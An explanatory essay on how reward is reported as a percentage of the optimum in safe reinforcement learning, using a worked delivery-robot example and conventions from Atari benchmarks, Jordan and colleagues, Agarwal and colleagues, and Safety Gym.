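# Reporting reward as a percentage of the optimum in safe reinforcement learning

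## What a percentage of the optimum claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At every step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number that records harm, such as a collision or a step into a forbidden zone. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping harm below a limit.

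Such an agent has two results, its reward and its harm, and papers often give the reward as a percentage of the best possible reward. They do this because reward has no natural unit and the amount available varies greatly between tasks. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), for example, puts a strong score at about 16,100 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, at 2,710 for the one-legged Hopper, and at −8 for a robot arm that reaches for a target. In a plain average over these tasks, a 10% gain on HalfCheetah would count for more than a 50% gain on Hopper. Dividing each score by the best possible score for its task seems to put them all on one scale. It also removes the unit. If a designer doubles every reward in a task, the score and the best possible score both double, and the percentage does not change.

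Reporting reward as a percentage of the optimum assumes that the task has a single optimum, that this optimum is known, and that a total reward of zero means no achievement. Each of these assumptions can fail in safe reinforcement learning, and each failure can change the percentage by tens of points even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

### Reward, cost and the limit

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run of the task. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it earns in an episode, usually averaged over many episodes because the policy and the environment can both be random. The *cost* is the total of the harm signal over an episode, averaged in the same way and kept separate from the reward. The *cost limit* is the largest expected cost per episode that the designer allows. Papers usually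 write it as d, and some as κ or ξ. The limit is a human choice, not a property of the task, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei make clear in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The standard mathematical description of a task is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more costs and a limit on each. With R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected cost, *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) gives the problem in its usual form:

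maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A policy with C(π) ≤ d is *feasible*. Many theoretical papers, including this one, discount the totals, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. Ray and colleagues use undiscounted sums over an episode of fixed length, and the example below does too.

The limit applies to the expected cost, so the cost of a single episode can exceed it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) describes seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Some limit the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state, and some require the cost to stay within the limit in every episode with probability one. The constraint on expected total cost is the most widely adopted, according to *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026).

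A task with a cost limit has two optima. The *unconstrained optimum* is the highest return that any policy can reach when cost is ignored. The *constrained optimum* is the highest return that any feasible policy can reach. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) writes the feasible policies as a subset of all policies, so the constrained optimum can never exceed the unconstrained one. The two are equal only if some feasible policy reaches the unconstrained optimum. Raising the limit d enlarges the subset, so the constrained optimum can rise but never fall.

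### A delivery robot

A robot makes ten trips in an episode. On each trip it can take a short route through a yard where people work, take a long route around the yard, or stand still.

| Choice for one trip | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 1 |
| Long route | 6 | 0 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |

If cost is ignored, the robot should take the short route every time, so the unconstrained optimum is 100, at a cost of 10. Ten long trips earn 60 at no cost. Each short trip that replaces a long one adds 4 to the return and 1 to the cost, so the best choice under the cost limit of 2 is two short trips and eight long ones. The constrained optimum is therefore 20 + 48 = 68. For any limit d between 0 and 10, it is 60 + 4d.

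Two other policies serve as the agents under test. Policy A takes the long route on all ten trips and earns 60 at cost 0, so it is safe but a little too cautious. Policy B takes five short and five long trips and earns 80 at cost 5, which is two and a half times the limit.

In the same example, a limit on expected cost allows single episodes to exceed it. Suppose the robot chooses at random at the start of each episode, making ten short trips with probability 0.2 and ten long ones otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and its expected return is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. By the definition above, this policy is feasible and optimal, although one episode in five has a cost of 10. If no episode were allowed to exceed the limit, the policy would be infeasible, while making two short and eight long trips in every episode would still be feasible. The meaning of even "100% of the constrained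 optimum" therefore depends on the kind of constraint.

Cost needs its own column because subtracting a penalty for it from the reward, and looking for the best total, would require the designer to choose the size of the penalty. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. In the robot example, with a penalty of p per unit of cost, a short trip is worth 10 − p and a long trip 6. For any p below 4, the best policy makes only short trips, at cost 10; for any p above 4, it makes only long trips, at cost 0. At exactly 4 the routes tie and every mixture of them is equally good, so no fixed penalty singles out the policy that the designer wanted.

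### Which optimum

Here are the two policies under test, together with the two that reach the optima, scored against each optimum in turn.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Share of unconstrained optimum (100) | Share of constrained optimum (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 long | 60 | 0 | 60% | 88% |
| 2 short, 8 long | 68 | 2 | 68% | 100% |
| B: 5 short, 5 long | 80 | 5 | 80% | 118% |
| 10 short | 100 | 10 | 100% | 147% |

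Policy A scores 60% or 88%, depending on a choice that the phrase "percentage of the optimum" leaves open. The *upper reference* is the return that a report counts as 100%, whether or not it is an optimum of any kind.

With the unconstrained optimum as upper reference, no feasible policy can score above 68%. Of the 40 points A lacks, 32 are due to the limit, and every safe policy loses them. Only 8 come from A's excess caution. In general, the score is the product of two factors: the policy's reward as a fraction of the safe optimum (60/68 for A), and the safe optimum as a fraction of the unconstrained one (68/100). A reader who sees only the 60% cannot separate them. Averaging over several tasks makes this worse, because the second factor differs from task to task. Suppose the two optima coincide in a second task. A perfect safe agent would score 68% on the robot task and 100% on the other,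 for an average of 84%. The missing 16 points would look like something a better algorithm could recover, although no safe algorithm could.

The constrained optimum is a fairer denominator for safe policies, but unsafe policies can score above 100% against it, as B does with 118%. No feasible policy can exceed 100%, so a higher score proves a violation if the reference really is the constrained optimum. A score below 100% does not show whether a policy is safe. For example, a robot that makes five short trips and one long trip and then stands still for four earns 56 at cost 5. That is an unremarkable 82% of the constrained optimum, but the policy is as unsafe as B.

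Policy B scores higher than policy A under both references, because dividing both rewards by the same constant preserves their order. Changing the denominator therefore doesn't make up for leaving out the cost. The percentage of the constrained optimum also depends on the limit. That optimum is 60 + 4d for a limit of d, so policy A scores 100% under a limit of 0, 88% under a limit of 2 and 75% under a limit of 5. Under a limit of 5, policy B becomes feasible and scores exactly 100%. Without the limit, this percentage is incomplete even as a statement about reward.

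### Where zero lies

A plain ratio treats a return of zero as 0%, so the percentage changes if a constant is added to every return. In the robot example, zero is the return from standing still. Suppose the designer subtracts 5 from the reward in each of the ten trip slots, including those in which the robot stands still, perhaps to reflect the hire of the robot. Every policy's return falls by 50, but the costs, the ranking of the policies and the differences between their returns stay the same. Policy A now earns 10, the unconstrained optimum is 50 and the constrained optimum is 18. A has therefore dropped from 60% to 20% of the unconstrained optimum and from 88% to 56% of the constrained optimum.

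The drift can go either way, and it can pass through nonsense, as other charges show.

| Change to the reward, per slot | Return of A | Constrained optimum | Plain ratio | Ratio after subtracting the standing-still return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 5 | 110 | 118 | 93% | 88% |
| None | 60 | 68 | 88% | 88% |
| Charge of 5 | 10 | 18 | 56% | 88% |
| Charge of 8 | −20 | −12 | 167% | 88% |

With the bonus, a robot that never moves scores 50/118, or 42% of the constrained optimum. With the charge of 8, the return of A and the optimum are both negative, and the worse of the two has the larger ratio. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) addresses a similar problem. It measures each agent's gain over a random policy as a share of a baseline algorithm's gain, and inverts the fraction when both gains are negative so that the better agent still gets the higher score. Ray and colleagues avoid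 the problem by requiring the returns they divide by to be strictly positive, but the ratio still depends on where zero lies on the return scale.

The charge preserves the ranking only because every episode has ten slots, whatever the robot does. A charge of 8 would make each long trip a net loss of 2 and each short trip a net gain of 2. If the robot could end an episode early, the best safe policy would be to make two short trips and switch off, for a return of 4. When the agent can influence the length of an episode, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the task.

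Researchers in combinatorial optimisation encountered the same problem earlier. They judge approximate algorithms by the ratio of the value found to the best value, and Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, survey the objections. One example is the vertex cover problem, which is to pick as few points in a network as possible so that every link has at least one picked end. A classic algorithm guarantees a cover at most twice the smallest size. But on most networks the smallest cover contains at least half of all points, so picking every point, the worst possible solution, meets the same guarantee. *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems* raises similar difficulties about the customary "percentage error" for problems whose variables can only be 0 or 1.

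No other formula for combining a score with the optimum will help. Ausiello and Paschos report a proof that no function of those two numbers alone can be stable when somebody rescales the objective and shifts its zero. Suppose a score is 60 and its optimum is 68. Stretching the scale and then shifting it can turn this pair into any other pair with the score below the optimum, such as 10 and 18 or 1 and 1,000. A measure unaffected by stretching and shifting would have to give all these pairs the same value, so it could not tell a good policy from a bad one.

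A third number repairs this. The *lower reference* is the return that a report counts as 0%, and the score becomes

(return − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference).

With the standing-still return as the lower reference, A scores (10 + 50) / (18 + 50) = 60/68 after the charge of 5. This is 88% again, the same as in every row of the table's last column. A return rescaled in this way, or by an upper reference alone, is a *normalised return*. Ausiello and Paschos favour the worst possible value as the lower reference. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does much the same for small problems, dividing an agent's shortfall from the optimum by the distance between the best policy and the worst.

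The repair requires choosing a lower reference. The worst value can be as hard to find as the best one, as Ausiello and Paschos note of the travelling salesman problem, where the worst solution is the longest tour. For a learning agent, finding the worst policy means solving a second learning problem with the reward reversed. A random policy is easier to compute, and *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one as its lower reference. A robot that picks among its three options with equal probability earns 53.3 on average, at a cost of 3.3, which is over the limit. With that as the lower reference, A scores (60 − 53.3) / (68 − 53.3), or 45%. Neither this score nor the earlier 88% changes with the charge per slot. The 45% measures how far A has come from random behaviour, while the 88% measures how far it has come from doing nothing.

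### An optimum nobody has computed

The robot's constrained optimum took a few lines of arithmetic. Larger problems like it can also be solved exactly if the states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that the usual shortcut for decision problems, working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action at each, can fail under a constraint, but that linear programming, which maximises a linear expression under linear limits, does find an optimal policy. If x is the robot's expected number of short trips and y its expected number of long ones, the program is to maximise 10x + 6y subject to x + y ≤ 10, x ≤ 2 and x, y ≥ 0.

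The optimal policy may be randomised. If the limit were 2.5, a robot that fixed its routes in advance could make only two short trips and would earn 68. One that also tossed a coin to decide the third trip would earn 70 at an expected cost of exactly 2.5. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages in a certain class of finite problems with K constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states.

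Most of the tasks on which researchers compare safe learning methods are not of this type. The agent is a simulated body whose state consists of continuous quantities such as positions, speeds and distance readings, so the linear program would need infinitely many variables, one for every combination of state and action. One can divide the continuous quantities into intervals and solve the resulting finite problem, and *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies how to approximate the optimal value with such finite models. The obstacle is the size of the finite problem, since twenty quantities with ten intervals each already give 10^20 cells. The simulator also provides only one next state at a time, not a table of transition probabilities, so researchers would have to estimate the table cell by cell.

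Reporting reward as a percentage of the optimum requires knowing the optimum. Ray and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as suited to problems in which judging behaviour is easier than generating the best behaviour by analysis or calculation. If so, people use it mostly where they cannot calculate the optimum.

Authors therefore use a stand-in. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* takes its "optimal" returns from previous works. Its table lists an optimal score of 1,000 for a simulated dog whether it is standing, walking, trotting or running, which looks more like the top of the scoring scale than a return that some policy has reached. Other authors train an agent that ignores cost. Tomilin and colleagues include one in their comparison and say only that it gives "a rough sense of the return achievable when safety is ignored". That wording is careful, because training can stop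 short of the unconstrained optimum as well as the constrained one.

The closest stand-in for the constrained optimum is the return of the best safe policy found so far. Suppose the robot's best known safe policy makes one short trip and nine long ones and earns 64. Policy A then scores 60/64, or 94%. When somebody later finds the policy that earns 68, A's score falls to 88% even though A has not changed. If nobody had found a better policy than A, A would have scored 100%. Using the best method in a comparison as the reference guarantees that some method always scores 100%. The return of a safe policy is only a lower bound on the constrained optimum. Estimating how much room for improvement remains also requires an upper bound, which can sometimes be derived from theory but not obtained by further training.

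If the best safe policy found reaches a fraction q of the constrained optimum, every plain ratio comes out too high by a factor of 1/q. For the robot, q is 64/68, or 94%, so the ratios are only about 6% too high. The error can be larger on other tasks, and on a hard task there is usually no way to tell how large. Suppose a method reaches exactly half of the constrained optimum on two tasks. If the best known safe policy reaches 94% of the optimum on the first task and only 50% on the second, the method scores 53% on the first and 100% on the second. When the quality of the best known policy is unknown, scores are therefore not comparable across tasks, which was the purpose of dividing by the optimum, and the harder task can look like the one that the method has solved.

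## Atari and general benchmarks: how normalised scores came into reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the formula with a lower and an upper reference goes back at least to work on video games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) released software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console. The program receives the screen, moves a simulated joystick and usually gets the change in the game's score as its reward. There is no separate cost, so the only difficulty was comparing rewards.

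They trained five agents on 55 games. All five used the same learning algorithm and differed in what they extracted from the screen or from the console's memory. Their names are Basic, BASS, DISCO, LSH and RAM. A plain average of the scores would have meant little, since Basic earned 62,687 points in Atlantis and −19 in Pong. For each game, Bellemare and colleagues therefore chose a range from r_min to r_max and rescaled a score s to

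z = (s − r_min) / (r_max − r_min).

Here r_min is the lower reference and r_max the upper one. Ideally, equal values of z in two games would mean equally good play. How close z comes to this depends on the range from r_min to r_max, and the paper tries three ranges.

### Three ranges for the same score

| Normalised score | Lower reference | Upper reference |
|---|---|---|
| Random-normalised | Zero | Size of the random agent's average score, ignoring its sign |
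| Baseline | Worst of 37 simple agents | Best of the 37 |
| Inter-algorithm | Worst of the five learners | Best of the five |

The random-normalised score is the learner's score divided by the random agent's, so adding a constant to every score changes it. It also varies widely between games. In Freeway the random agent scores almost nothing, so the learners' 10 to 20 points become normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids the random agent averages 1,527 and the best learner 907, so no learner's normalised score exceeds 0.6.

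The 37 simple agents used for the baseline score are the random one, 18 that repeat a single action for the whole game, and 18 that repeat a single action 95% of the time and otherwise act at random. Their scores give a sensible range in most games, but in Zaxxon the best of them scored 2 points. If the worst scored 0, LSH's 3,365 points become a normalised score of about 1,680. Bellemare and colleagues note that LSH looks far better on the average baseline score only because of Zaxxon.

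Inter-algorithm scores always fall between 0 and 1, because the best learner in each game scores 1 and the worst 0. However, a score of 1 does not measure how well the best learner plays. In Venture, BASS scored 66 points and the other four learners scored nothing, so BASS gets 1.0, although none of the agents came close to human play. Bellemare and colleagues recommend inter-algorithm scores only as a complement to other measures.

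In the delivery example, an inter-algorithm comparison of the two policies under test gives the safe policy A (return 60) a score of 0 and the unsafe policy B (return 80) a score of 1. If the best safe policy (return 68) is also included, it scores 0.4. The formula stretches a small difference in reward across the whole scale, and the unsafe policy sets the top of that scale.

### Human play as 100%

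Later Atari research settled on the *human-normalised score*, which uses another pair of references. A random agent scores 0 and an average human scores 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes this convention.

Bellemare and colleagues had already considered using human scores as a reference but had reservations, because people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge to a game that a general learning program lacks. The researchers still recorded a beginner's scores in a few games. The table below applies the later formula to those scores, for the BASS agent and for UCT, a search method that tries out moves in a copy of the game before making them.

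| Game | Random | Beginner | BASS | UCT | BASS, human-normalised | UCT, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 620 | 860 | 290,700 | 172% | 87,500% |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 6,087 | 6,459 | 12,860 | 107% | 226% |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 820 | 2,069 | 22,610 | 252% | 2,760% |

The comparison with UCT is unfair to the learners, which had no copy of the game to experiment in, but it shows that much higher scores are possible. BASS has a higher human-normalised score in Asterix than in H.E.R.O., yet it earns only 0.3% of UCT's score in Asterix and half of UCT's score in H.E.R.O. An average human is presumably a stronger reference than a beginner, but Agarwal and colleagues still report two algorithms with human-normalised scores above 50, or 5,000%, in James Bond. "Human level" is a meaningful target for some purposes, but it has no fixed relation to the optimum.

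### Where random play falls in the range

Using each task's true minimum and maximum to avoid the arbitrariness can also go wrong, as Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* with an example of two environments. The halfway agent's returns are added here to complete the arithmetic.

| | First environment | Second environment |
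|---|---|---|
| Minimum return | −100 | 10 |
| Maximum return | 10 | 1,000 |
| Random play | 0 | 20 |
| Random play, normalised | 91% | 1% |
| Agent halfway from random play to the maximum | 5 | 510 |
| Halfway agent, normalised | 95% | 51% |

The halfway agent has made the same progress in both environments, but its scores differ by 44 points. Averaging over the two environments does not remove the distortion. An agent that masters the first environment and plays randomly in the second averages 51%, while one that does the reverse averages 95%. The ranking depends mostly on the second environment, because an agent that starts from random play can gain 99 points there and only 9 in the first.

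Human-normalised scores use random play as the lower reference, which has the advantage of putting the halfway agent at 50% in both environments. But random play is not always a sensible floor. In the Atari game Journey Escape, an agent that never acts scores 0, Basic scores −8,441 and the random agent scores −18,202. Basic closes more than half the gap between random play and inaction, but it still does worse than an agent that never acts.

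Jordan and colleagues raise other objections that changing the floor does not answer. A linear scale counts a gain from 0.8 to 0.89 the same as one from 0.9 to 0.99, even if the second is harder to achieve. If the range comes from the algorithms being compared, adding a very poor one makes all the others look good. For example, adding a robot that stands still to the delivery comparison raises policy A's score from 0 to 75%, because A's return is 60 and the range now runs from 0 to 80.

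The most damaging criticism applies to scores that divide by another algorithm's return, because changing the denominator can change which of two algorithms has the higher average. Suppose algorithm X earns 10 on one task and 40 on another, and algorithm Y earns 20 and 25. Y has the higher average when the scores are divided by X's returns (1.31 to 1), but X has the higher average when they are divided by Y's (1.05 to 1).

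| Denominator | Average ratio of X | Average ratio of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Returns of X | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Returns of Y | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Y wins by a wide margin in the first row and loses in the second, although both rows use the same four returns. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes a root, removes this reversal but none of the other problems. Dividing by a positive constant preserves the order of policies on a single task, as it did for A and B, but does not guarantee this across several tasks, including when the denominator is the return of an unconstrained agent.

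### Ranking against a distribution

Jordan and colleagues propose scoring returns by rank instead of distance. The *performance percentile* of a return x is the fraction of many runs of a reference algorithm on the same task that earned x or less. If ten runs of some algorithm on the delivery task earn 30, 42, 48, 50, 54, 56, 58, 62, 64 and 66, policy A's return of 60 has a percentile of 70%.

Stretching or shifting the reward scale does not change this number. Ausiello and Paschos's impossibility result does not rule it out, because that result covers only measures built from a score and an optimum, and a percentile uses a whole distribution. The percentile also reflects how hard a gain is for the reference algorithm, since a gain that takes an agent past many of the algorithm's runs counts for more than an equal gain that passes none. Any policy that beats all ten runs scores 100%, however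 large its margin, so the best safe policy, with 68, and policy B, with 80, get the same score.

The choice of reference algorithm could still favour some algorithms over others. Jordan and colleagues address this with a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm and tries to get a high percentile, while the other picks the task and the reference algorithm and tries to make that percentile low. The game's equilibrium sets how much each pairing of task and reference algorithm counts towards an algorithm's final score, so that no algorithm gains an advantage from a task that happens to suit it.

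Jordan and colleagues tested the procedure with 11 algorithms on 15 small tasks, running each combination 10,000 times. They drew each algorithm's settings at random from fixed ranges instead of tuning them. The best algorithm scored 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.55), and PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, came last with 0.05. They observe that all the algorithms come close to optimal when properly tuned and differ mainly in how often an untuned run succeeds or fails. That frequency is useful to measure, but it is a property of the training procedure, not of the best policy it can find. PPO's score therefore does not mean that it reached 5% of the optimum.

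Jordan and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 10,000 runs per algorithm and task. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, even five runs on each of about fifty Atari games take more than 1,000 days of graphics-processor time.

### Summaries for a handful of runs

Agarwal and colleagues assume that most researchers can do only 3 to 10 runs per task and try to learn as much as possible from them. They accept normalised scores as given and ask how to summarise them.

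Their case study covers five algorithms on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs of each algorithm. They drew small samples from these runs to see what a paper with only a few runs would have reported. The usual summary, the median over games, was unreliable. For one algorithm, the expected median differed by 0.03 between samples of 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of its average lead over a competitor. They estimate that a trustworthy median needs 50 to 100 runs.

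They recommend several replacements. To illustrate these, suppose an algorithm's eight runs, pooled over all tasks, have the normalised scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 50.

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 6.66 |
| Median | 0.40 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.50 |
| Optimality gap, target 1 | 0.49 |
| Optimality gap, target 2 | 1.34 |

Nearly all of the mean comes from a single run. The median doesn't depend on how high that run scored, but it would also stay the same if the three lowest scores fell to zero. The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, here 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. It resists outliers like the 50, uses half of the runs, and needs fewer runs than the median to give a stable estimate.

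A *performance profile* is a curve that gives, for every possible score, the fraction of runs above it. In the example, 62.5% of the runs lie above 0.25 and 25% lie above 1. Bellemare and colleagues drew similar curves in 2012 from each game's average score. Agarwal and colleagues use the individual runs instead, which removes a bias and limits the influence of any one run. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, that algorithm is better at every score threshold. On large benchmarks the curves usually cross, and then the ranking depends on which scores the reader cares about.

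The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, counting runs above the target as a shortfall of zero. The usual target is 1.0, which on Atari means human level. Despite its name, the measure does not use the optimum. Agarwal and colleagues say that using it means assuming that improvements beyond the target matter little, and that one may choose another target. In the example, moving the target from 1 to 2 nearly triples the gap for the same runs. An algorithm with a gap of zero may still be far from the best possible play, as UCT's scores in Asterix suggest.

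In safe reinforcement learning, capping scores at the constrained optimum means that an unsafe policy can at most tie with the best safe one. With that optimum at 68, policy B's 118% becomes a gap of 0, the same as the best safe policy's, while A's gap is 0.12. B still beats A, so the cap reduces the advantage of breaking the limit without removing it, and the cost has to be reported next to the gap.

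Papers on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games that tests whether agents can generalise, often divided each score by PPO's, since most of the new methods built on PPO. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games with very large ratios then dominated the mean, and they recommend normalising by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead. This seems to contradict Jordan and colleagues, who give an example of two environments where min-max normalisation fails. The two positions are compatible if the minimum is close to the score of random play in every game, because the distortion in that example comes entirely from random play scoring at 91% of the range in one environment and 1% in the other. Anyone who uses a min-max scale can check this by reporting the normalised score of a random agent.

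Some published claims of improvement would have been doubtful whichever reference scores were used. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how likely Procgen methods were to outperform the methods they had supposedly improved on. Many of the probabilities were only 50% to 70%, and one was only 40% to 50%, so in that case the supposedly weaker method was, if anything, more likely to do better. These probabilities don't measure the size of an improvement, but reporting a percentage to a decimal place means little when it is unclear whether the method improved at all.

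They also found that some papers reported the average score over the last episodes of training, while others reported the best evaluation at any point during training. On the 26 Atari games, switching between these conventions changed the results by more than the actual difference between the algorithms. Selecting lucky results in this way can also inflate an upper reference, for instance when it is the highest return among recorded runs, and every method measured against that reference then scores too low.

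### When the denominator is negative

All of these formulas work only if the upper reference score is higher than the lower one. In Boxing, the beginner in the 2012 experiments averaged −2 and the random agent about −1, so the human reference is below the random one. The RAM agent averaged 44, far better than either, but its human-normalised score is negative.

The same thing can happen when the upper reference is a trained agent, since training sometimes ends below random play. *Absolute Policy Optimization* uses the older algorithm TRPO as the upper reference on 62 Atari games. It inverts the fraction when TRPO and the agent under test both score below random play. This corrects the score in that case, but not when only TRPO scores below random play. The 2012 Asteroids scores, where the random agent averaged 1,526.7, illustrate both cases if BASS replaces TRPO as the upper reference.

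| Agent | Score | Gain over random | Plain fraction | With the inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSH | 590.7 | −936.0 | 129% | 78% |
| BASS (upper reference) | 800.3 | −726.4 | 100% | 100% |
| RAM | 907.3 | −619.4 | 85% | 117% |
| Breadth-first search | 3,127.4 | 1,600.7 | −220% | −220% |
| UCT | 4,660.6 | 3,133.9 | −431% | −431% |

Among the three learners, the plain fraction ranks the worst agent first, and the inversion restores the right order. But the two search methods beat random play while the reference does not, so only the reference's gain is negative and the inversion does not apply. Both methods get negative scores, and the better one scores lower. The score also jumps at the level of random play. An agent just below that level has a tiny negative gain, and dividing by it produces an enormous positive score, while an agent just above it scores slightly less than zero.

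This problem is more likely with safe agents than with ordinary ones, because a random policy can earn reward by breaking the limit. In the delivery example, the random robot earns 53.3 at a cost of 3.3. Suppose the upper reference is a very cautious trained robot that makes eight long trips, stands still twice and earns 48, so its gain over random play is −5.3. Policy A is safe and earns more than both robots, with a gain of 6.7, but its normalised score is −125%.

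Counting the games each algorithm wins avoids the division. *Absolute Policy Optimization* reports that its method had the highest average reward at the end of training in 29 of the 62 games, against 17 for PPO, 12 for TRPO and 3 for a fourth algorithm, with one tie. A win by one point counts as much as a win by thousands, so a count cannot replace a measure of how far apart the algorithms are, but a higher reward counts as better in every game. Reporting the raw returns of the agent and both references would also preserve that ordering, and would let readers calculate any ratio they want.

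### Ceilings listed as optimal scores

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* lists an optimal score of 1,000 for its simulated dog. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of control tasks with simulated bodies, Agarwal and colleagues divide every return by 1,000, which they call the maximum score. This supports reading the dog's figure as the highest possible score.

A ceiling of this kind is an upper bound on the optimum, and there may be no policy that reaches it. A dog that has to run, for example, loses reward while it gets up to speed. If the ceiling were 1,000 and the best possible return were 900, a perfect agent would score 90%, and the missing 10 points would look like room for improvement. This error makes scores too low, whereas using the best known policy's return as the reference makes them too high. When both numbers are available, the optimum lies between them. With a ceiling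 of 1,000 and a best known return of 850, an agent that earns 800 has reached between 80% and 94% of the optimum.

With a cost limit, the ceiling stays valid but usually becomes looser. The delivery robot can earn at most 10 per trip, so its ceiling of 100 equals the unconstrained optimum, and no safe robot can earn more than 68% of that ceiling.

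## Safety Gym: reward as a share of what an unconstrained agent earns

Many tasks in safe reinforcement learning have no known maximum return, so researchers can train an agent that ignores safety costs and use its return as the upper reference. Ray and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced Safety Gym, a benchmark OpenAI published in November 2019.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point turns and moves on a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot learns to move to a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. It earns a reward for each goal it reaches and smaller rewards for moving towards one. It is meant to avoid forbidden zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each of the nine pairings of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0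 contains nothing unsafe, so 18 environments have a constraint. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, so a feasible agent behaves unsafely in at most 2.5% of its steps on average.

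### Final return, final cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues measure the average return and average cost per episode at the end of training. They also measure the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, because the final cost leaves out accidents early in training. They expect that some agents will eventually have to learn in the real world, where those accidents would do actual damage.

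The Safety Gym paper calls the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and gives three reasons for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It is also easy to check against the limit. With 1,000 steps per episode and a limit of 25, the average cost per training episode was within the limit if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

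Comparing runs of different lengths is imperfect, as Ray and colleagues admit, because early harm can have less effect on the average in a longer run. Suppose an agent's cost is 100 per episode for the first 1,000 episodes and 10 per episode after that. Its cost rate is 0.055 after 2,000 episodes and 0.019 after 10,000. The early accidents are the same, but only the longer run is below 0.025.

The cost rate counts all cost, including cost within the limit. Ray and colleagues justify this by saying that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk, but whether they do depends on the kind of harm. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a cumulative budget suits quantities such as fuel or total exposure, but not always limits that apply at every step, such as a maximum force on a joint.

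Ray and colleagues also concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the swings are clearly worse. This can happen with the *Lagrangian* methods in their comparison, which subtract a penalty for cost from the reward. During training, the penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The delivery robot's best policy flips from ten short trips to ten long ones as the penalty passes 4. A learner that switched completely each time the penalty crossed 4 could spend a fifth of its training at cost 10 and the rest at cost 0. Its cost rate would be 0.2 per trip, the same as for a robot that always makes two short trips and eight long ones. Its final return would be 100 or 60, depending on when training stopped.

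Measuring the severity of each violation can distinguish these runs. The swings themselves can also be reduced. Achiam (2021) reports in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a small change to how the penalty adjusts made Lagrangian methods significantly more stable on Safety Gym.

### The three formulas

To compare algorithms across environments, Ray and colleagues divide each measure by the result of their own unconstrained PPO agent in the same environment. With d for the cost limit, the formulas are:

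normalised return = return / PPO's return

normalised violation = max(0, cost − d) / max(ε, PPO's cost − d), with ε = 0.000001

normalised cost rate = cost rate / PPO's cost rate

PPO's return and cost are averages over the last five rounds of training, and its cost rate is the value after the last round. PPO scores 1.0 on all three measures, provided its cost is above the limit.

Suppose PPO learns to make ten short trips in the delivery task, for a return of 100 at cost 10. Policy A (return 60, cost 0) has a normalised return of 0.60 and a violation of 0. Policy B (return 80, cost 5) has a normalised return of 0.80 and a violation of (5 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.375, which means its excess over the limit is 37.5% of PPO's. B's cost is two and a half times the limit, but readers could easily take 0.375 to mean 37.5% over the limit.

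Ray and colleagues require PPO's return, cost and cost rate to be strictly positive. A PPO return of zero would leave the normalised return undefined, and a negative one would rank worse robots first, as with the Atari scores. Returns can be negative in these tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, keeps the small rewards for movement, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the total can become negative if the agent moves far enough from its goal.

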